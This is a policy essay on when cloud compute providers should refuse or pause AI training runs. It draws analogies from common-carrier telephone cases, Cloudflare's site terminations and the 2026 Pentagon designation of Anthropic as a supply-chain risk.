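In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized the US decision to allow sales of more advanced AI chips to China, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, whose company makes the chips, dismissed such comparisons when Patel raised them in their April interview.

Huang is right that a chip is not a bomb. Nuclear weapons have no civilian customers, while the Nvidia processors that train frontier models also run weather forecasts and video games. A country with a warehouse full of them has no weapon until somebody builds a dangerous model, and perhaps not even then. Enriched uranium is a closer comparison, because it has peaceful uses and its danger depends on the amount, the degree of enrichment and the buyer. The comparison is still loose, because physicists can measure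 how near a batch of uranium is to weapons grade, but nobody can measure how near a cluster is to a dangerous model without knowing what its owner intends to train.

Amodei's analogy is bad, but that doesn't undermine his point that a seller should care who the buyer is when the product could contribute to a disaster. Huang did not really argue the opposite, since he defended the sales to China on their merits. Both men also have money at stake, because Huang sells the chips and Amodei competes with Chinese developers who want them. If large clusters deserve the caution people apply to nuclear material, that includes the clusters Anthropic rents.

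How much caution AI compute deserves depends on what the models trained on it can do, and the evidence that they can be dangerous has become much harder to dismiss. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software, and gave it to selected organizations so they could repair their systems first.

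These are a developer's judgments about its own work, and a company that calls its product dangerous may be advertising its power. But holding back a finished model costs the developer money, which makes the claim more credible. The cyber evidence is also easier to check, because others can confirm whether a software flaw exists. Testing whether a model would help somebody make a weapon is much harder, because making one also takes materials, laboratory skill and luck.

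Safety officials can estimate the toll from a ruptured chlorine car because cars have ruptured before and they know how the gas spreads. Nobody has a comparable basis for the 0.1 percent in the example above, because there is no record of such accidents, and estimates from informed people differ enormously. This uncertainty is sometimes a reason to wait, but it is a poor reason for a supplier to assume the number is zero.

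### Danger in transit and danger after delivery

Even if an agency wrote good rules for frontier training, the railroad comparison would still have a large gap. The danger in the rail cases was an accident in transit, such as a crate exploding in an office, a tank car breaking open in Houston, or spent fuel leaking beside the track. The railroad's job ended at delivery, and the safety rules covered the part of the journey it controlled. If the customer in Plaquemine had later used the chlorine to poison somebody, no one would have blamed the railroad for delivering it.

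Training a model rarely hurts anyone while the chips are running. The worst risks for a compute provider mostly come later, from what the finished model does or what people do with it, perhaps years afterward and on another company's machines. Unlike a railroad, which delivers the same chlorine it picked up, a compute cluster turns data and code into something new. The provider's contribution is therefore closer to that of the company that sold the chlorine, or the equipment for making it, than to that of the railroad.

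Some of the risk does resemble that of hauling a tank car. While a developer trains a model in a cloud provider's data center, the model is stored on the provider's equipment and could be stolen from it. The provider is partly responsible for guarding the model, just as a railroad is responsible for maintaining its track. If the provider's poor security let a dangerous model leak, it could not blame the customer under any neutrality rule. The Nitro-Glycerine Case would be little help either, because the provider would know that it held something valuable and possibly dangerous.

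Rules on data-center security could thus do for compute what the tank-car rules did for chlorine, and a provider that followed them would have a fair excuse if thieves got through anyway. They would not make the model safe, just as a sound tank car does not control what the buyer does with the gas. To make the model safe, the rules would also have to cover the developer, and the provider would have to check that the developer had met them before switching on the cluster, much as a uranium supplier checks a buyer's license.

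## Who should decide when service is refused

A license would settle who may start a large training run, but somebody also has to decide when to stop serving a customer who has already started. The cloud company could decide for itself, a public authority could decide for it, or the company could decide under published rules and let the customer appeal to someone outside. A provider has to defend a decision it makes on its own judgment, but mostly doesn't have to defend following a lawful order. California's telephone companies worked under something like each arrangement during a long police campaign against illegal betting on horse races.

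### Bookmakers on the line

In 1939 Russell Brophy and a partner supplied racing news from a Los Angeles office with a hundred telephone lines. Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, wrote to the telephone company that bookmakers depended on the news service and asked it to cut the lines immediately. The company told the partners it would do so within days, and they sued to stop it. The state later prosecuted Brophy for perjury over his sworn statements in that lawsuit about his dealings with bookmakers.

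In *People v. Brophy* (1942), the California Court of Appeal threw out Brophy's conviction. Justice White reasoned that the sworn statements could not have mattered to the lawsuit, because the company's defense rested on Warren's letter and Warren had no power to give the company orders. Only the state's railroad commission, which supervised utilities, could do that.

The commission let the company disconnect a customer whose use of the line was illegal. But supplying racing news was legal, and only the bookmakers at the other end were breaking the law. White wrote that carriers are "not the censors of public or private morals". A telephone company could no more refuse Brophy service than a railroad could refuse to carry a passenger because its officers knew he was going to a bookmaker's.

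If a cloud company's customer lawfully trains a model and the customer's users later do harm with it, the cloud company is in a similar position to the telephone company. But the comparison is a weaker defense for the cloud company, because it has no duty to serve. The stakes also differ, because White had to consider nothing worse than illegal bets, and it is worth tolerating some of those to keep telephone companies out of their customers' affairs.

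In 1945 a New York court followed *Brophy* in *Shillitani v. Valentine*, agreeing that a telephone company needs more than suspicion to refuse service. It added that nobody can force the company to serve an illegal business. Hagan, in *Wire Communications Utilities and Bookmaking*, called this a dilemma for the utilities, which had to accept all comers but did not have to serve customers reasonably sure to use the service for crime. The companies had to tell these customers from the rest and were badly placed to do so.

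In 1948, California's utility commission took the decision to refuse service away from telephone companies. Its new rule required them to disconnect any line they had reasonable cause to think was being used to break the law, and a letter from any law enforcement official counted as reasonable cause. The customer could complain to the commission afterward but could not sue the company. In one case (California Public Utilities Commission, 1959), the company received a letter from the Los Angeles police on June 24 and had disconnected the line by June 27.

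### What process a customer was due

Edgar Sokol ran a club that telephoned horse-racing predictions to members who paid five dollars in dues. Everyone later agreed this was legal. On October 11, 1961, San Francisco's police chief wrote that he had reason to believe Sokol's telephones were helping bookmakers, and the telephone company disconnected them two days later. The commission restored service temporarily on October 27, and in January it found too little evidence of illegal use.

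Sokol kept fighting the rule itself, and in 1966 he won in the California Supreme Court in *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission*. The court held that the police must first convince an impartial tribunal that they have probable cause, roughly as they would to get a search warrant. The customer must then get a prompt chance to respond and get the service back. The attorney general had argued that bookmakers would use any delay to arrange new lines. Justice Mosk pointed out that the company had taken two days to act on the letter, and saw no reason why the police could not get approval in about the same time.

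Sokol got no damages from the telephone company. Mosk thought it unfair to punish a company for obeying a commission order that looked valid but turned out to be unconstitutional. He also thought the company should not have had to investigate the police chief's claim, since that would have given a private corporation the work of both police and courts.

The commission rewrote its rule to require a magistrate to sign a finding of probable cause. Marvin Goldin brought the next challenge. His 39 lines connected customers with massage and modeling services that the police said were a front for prostitution. A judge signed the finding on March 7, 1977, and the company cut the lines on March 11. Hearings began ten days later, the commission restored service on April 5 while it considered the case, and it ruled against Goldin on July 26.

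In 1979 the California Supreme Court upheld that result in *Goldin v. Public Utilities Commission* but narrowed the rule for future cases. A magistrate who orders a cutoff before any hearing must also find that waiting would create significant dangers to public health, safety or welfare. Justice Manuel contrasted telephones used to plan a series of bombings with telephones used to plan one petty theft. Three of the seven justices objected to a further order that barred Goldin from getting any new business line without the commission's permission. They thought the state should have to prove its case again if he applied.

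Congress had chosen a simpler system in 1961. Under the federal statute (U.S. Code, 2011), a telephone company that receives written notice from a law enforcement agency that a line is being used for illegal interstate gambling must end the service after reasonable notice to the customer. No judge has to approve the cutoff first. The company owes no damages for complying, and the customer can go to court to get the line back. The wording was unchanged in July 2026. California's system, by contrast, required a judge's approval but no warning to the customer.

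Neutral carriers therefore regularly refused customers, but on the judgment of a police chief, a magistrate or a commission, and the law protected them when that judgment was wrong. This kind of neutrality is more demanding than the one compute providers usually claim, because it requires a carrier to cut people off when the proper authority tells it to. It also requires a law for that authority to enforce. The police could send notices about gambling because legislatures had made gambling a crime.

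### Cloudflare decides alone

Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic, had no such authority to follow when it dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, in August 2017. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the tipping point came when the people behind the site claimed that Cloudflare secretly supported them. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, he called his own decision dangerous. He argued that customers should be able to know the rules in advance, and that legislators, courts and the police have the legitimacy to restrict content that companies lack. EFF quoted him as saying that he "woke up in a bad mood" and that nobody should have that power.

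He used it again two years later. After a gunman who had apparently posted on the forum 8chan killed 20 people in El Paso, Prince wrote in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that the site was lawless by design and had inspired tragedies. He said Cloudflare still felt "incredibly uncomfortable about playing the role of content arbiter". He noted that American free speech law lets Cloudflare choose its customers, so he never claimed that the company had to serve anyone.

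On August 31, 2022, during a campaign to make Cloudflare drop Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users harassed transgender people, the company announced that it had been wrong to terminate service in two earlier cases. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Starzak compared its security services to a telephone company, which does not cut off racists for what they say. They reported that after each termination, many more authoritarian governments had asked Cloudflare to drop human rights groups, often quoting the company's own justification.

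Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms three days later. According to Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), threats on the site had escalated over 48 hours into an emergency that endangered lives. The company had been alerting police in several jurisdictions for two weeks, but the danger was growing faster than they were responding. It wanted infrastructure companies to have a way to work quickly with legal authorities in such cases. Because none existed, it was making "this uncomfortable emergency decision alone".

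Although Cloudflare broke its firm principle three days after announcing it, its complaint was reasonable, and it applies more strongly to compute. Telephone companies could turn to a commission, and Cloudflare could at least turn to police who could act on threats of violence. A cloud company worried about a lawful but reckless training run has neither a commission to turn to nor police who could act.

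### Private power over infrastructure

After the Kiwi Farms decision, EFF argued that internet infrastructure companies should not judge what people say, because they seldom know enough to weigh the harm on each side and users usually can't appeal. Groups with little money or power suffer most because they have the fewest alternatives. EFF's example was Switter, a network for sex workers that Cloudflare dropped in 2018 because of an anti-trafficking law. That decision drew much less public notice than Cloudflare's other decisions.

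The opposing view is that the law often fails to protect people. Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong* argued that Cloudflare was a legitimate target for pressure because police and legislators did not take online harassment seriously enough, and that its earlier refusals had pushed the Daily Stormer and 8chan out of the mainstream. Tech Policy Press added that police and courts have a poor record with the communities these sites target, so choosing to leave everything to legal process also harms people. I find both arguments fairly convincing about Kiwi Farms.

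 They carry over badly to refusals in general, because they depend on the company having judged the customer correctly.

Within months EFF changed its mind about Cloudflare, though not about the principle. Kiwi Farms had come back online with free software, a little slower than before, so Cloudflare's service had not been essential. EFF concluded that a business that "isn't really crucial to keeping a site online" should not claim infrastructure status or compare itself to a utility. Infrastructure status depends on whether the customer has a realistic alternative, which can vary by customer.

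Small customers can move easily, so under that test their provider has little claim to be infrastructure. A frontier developer in the middle of a training run can't, so on EFF's reasoning the provider's power over it most needs a check. But that developer is also the customer whose work could do the most damage. Someone should be able to stop the run, but it probably shouldn't be a company that sells a competing model and answers to nobody for the decision.

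### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Handing the decision to the government has its own dangers, as Anthropic found in 2026. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and its terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), quoting the court's account, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded on February 24 that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic refused two days later. On March 4 Anthropic learned that the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

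Fortune (2026) reported that the designation was widely criticized because the rule was meant for foreign adversaries who might sabotage a system. The designation also put the big cloud companies in a difficult position, because they sell to the military, supply Anthropic with computing power and offer Claude to their own customers.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all kept Anthropic's models available after the Pentagon's designation of the company. Microsoft told CNN, in a report carried by KQ2, that its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that Claude could stay available to every customer except the Pentagon. Google said the decision "does not preclude us from working with Anthropic on non-defense related projects", according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026), and Amazon took the same position. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon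 ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reported that the companies gave these assurances through spokespeople and that none had issued a public statement. AppleInsider reported that a trade group that includes Microsoft, Google and Nvidia also wrote to the Pentagon about the designation.

This is close to how a good carrier would behave. The companies obeyed the order but otherwise kept serving Anthropic. They had other reasons to do so, since all three had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. The order was also narrow. Amodei stressed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. If it had covered all business with Anthropic, each cloud company might have had to choose between the military and one of its largest customers before any court ruled.

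The courts took months to rule and reached different conclusions. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Judge Katsas concluded that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

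For a compute provider, the ruling means that judging how customers use its service carries a risk when the customer is the government. The law behind the designation lets the Pentagon stop buying but doesn't let it force anyone to sell. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has renewed many times, comes closer to compelling sales. Presidents have used it to make companies accept defense orders and fill them ahead of others, and it protects companies from damages for complying. Amodei wrote in February that officials had threatened to use it to remove Anthropic's restrictions. A cloud company under such an order could fairly say it had no choice. But the act serves the government's needs and gives an ordinary developer no right to demand a cluster.

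Informal pressure is harder for a customer to challenge than a formal order. According to the opinion in *Sokol*, Rhode Island's highest court held in 1954 that a man whose telephone was removed at the police's request could not invoke the Constitution, because the telephone company was private. The California judges reached a different result only because a state rule had required the company to act. A developer may therefore have less protection when a cloud company drops it at an official's informal request than when the official issues a formal order. White had seen the same problem in Warren's letter, which he called "an order in polite terms".

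### Right-to-compute laws

Some states have tried to limit the government's side of this power. Montana was the first, in April 2025. Its Right to Compute Act requires any state or local restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and the government usually loses. Legislators in several other states have since introduced similar bills.

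Despite its name, Montana's Right to Compute Act restricts only governments. If every cloud company refused a Montana developer, the developer would have no claim against any of them under the act. A common-carrier law, by contrast, generally requires companies to serve customers.

The act could still matter to a provider, because a Montana agency that ordered a cloud company to stop a training run would have to justify the order under that strict test. The act's examples of compelling interests include stopping fraud and harmful deepfakes, and preventing a catastrophe would surely qualify too. Narrow tailoring would be harder to show, and a short pause of one run would be more likely to meet that requirement than a general ban. State law can't bind federal agencies, so a national rule on frontier training would override the act where the two conflict. In the meantime, such laws make states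 less likely to decide when service is refused, which leaves more of those decisions to providers.

### Whether an order could arrive in time

Cutting off a harmless developer and failing to cut off a dangerous one are both mistakes, but the first is easier to undo. Developers save copies of a model regularly during training, so a run stopped by mistake can usually resume from the last copy. At $2 an hour per chip, stopping 100,000 chips for a week wastes about $34 million, but somebody can repay that. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once thieves have copied it, or compensate people it has helped to kill.

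If a week's pause had one chance in 3,000 of preventing $100 billion of damage, it would roughly break even. But this calculation can justify pausing almost anyone, since a worried official can always suppose a larger disaster. Twenty false alarms would waste nearly $700 million, and a pause prevents nothing unless somebody uses the time to fix the problem.

The harm from a wrongful cutoff also cannot always be undone. Sokol got his telephones back after two weeks, but Mosk treated his club as a prime example of how even a short loss of service can ruin a business, and the company owed him nothing. A frontier developer could lose customers and staff to a rival during a long stoppage. Switching off a finished model that hospitals or businesses rely on immediately harms people who have done nothing wrong. The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for training than for a service already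 in use.

Emergency orders can be quick. Goldin lost his lines four days after the judge's finding against him. Full review is much slower. Goldin's final ruling came more than four months after the cutoff, and Anthropic waited nearly seven months for the D.C. Circuit. A large training run may take four months, so a developer that had to win its case before resuming could lose the whole run even if it was right. Whoever stops a run should therefore have to justify the stoppage within days or weeks.

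Gathering evidence takes the longest. The police investigated the massage services for almost two years before they went to a judge. Nobody could investigate a training run that slowly, but a cloud company already knows enough about its largest customers to help an agency start investigating while the company is still installing the machines for the run.

Courts lack a legal standard for training AI models. A magistrate can ask whether someone is probably running an illegal betting business, but usually has no similar rule to apply to a developer who trains a model carelessly. Even a court that could act quickly might therefore have no grounds to act.

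With such a standard, the third arrangement looks best for the largest runs. A provider with specific evidence of serious danger could pause a run for a short fixed period, on grounds it had published in advance, and would have to tell the developer and an agency why. The run would then resume unless the agency persuaded a judge, using something like Goldin's test of significant danger. The law could protect the provider from damages for an honest pause, as it protected the telephone companies, but make it pay damages if it had paused the run to hurt a competitor. An agency that found the danger first could go to the judge directly.

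A provider would have less reason to stay silent under this scheme, because speaking up would not leave it to decide alone or bear all the consequences of a mistake. The scheme would work only while the model was still on the provider's machines. Copying a finished model to another company's data center can take only hours, and cutting off the customer after that would do little to stop the model's use.
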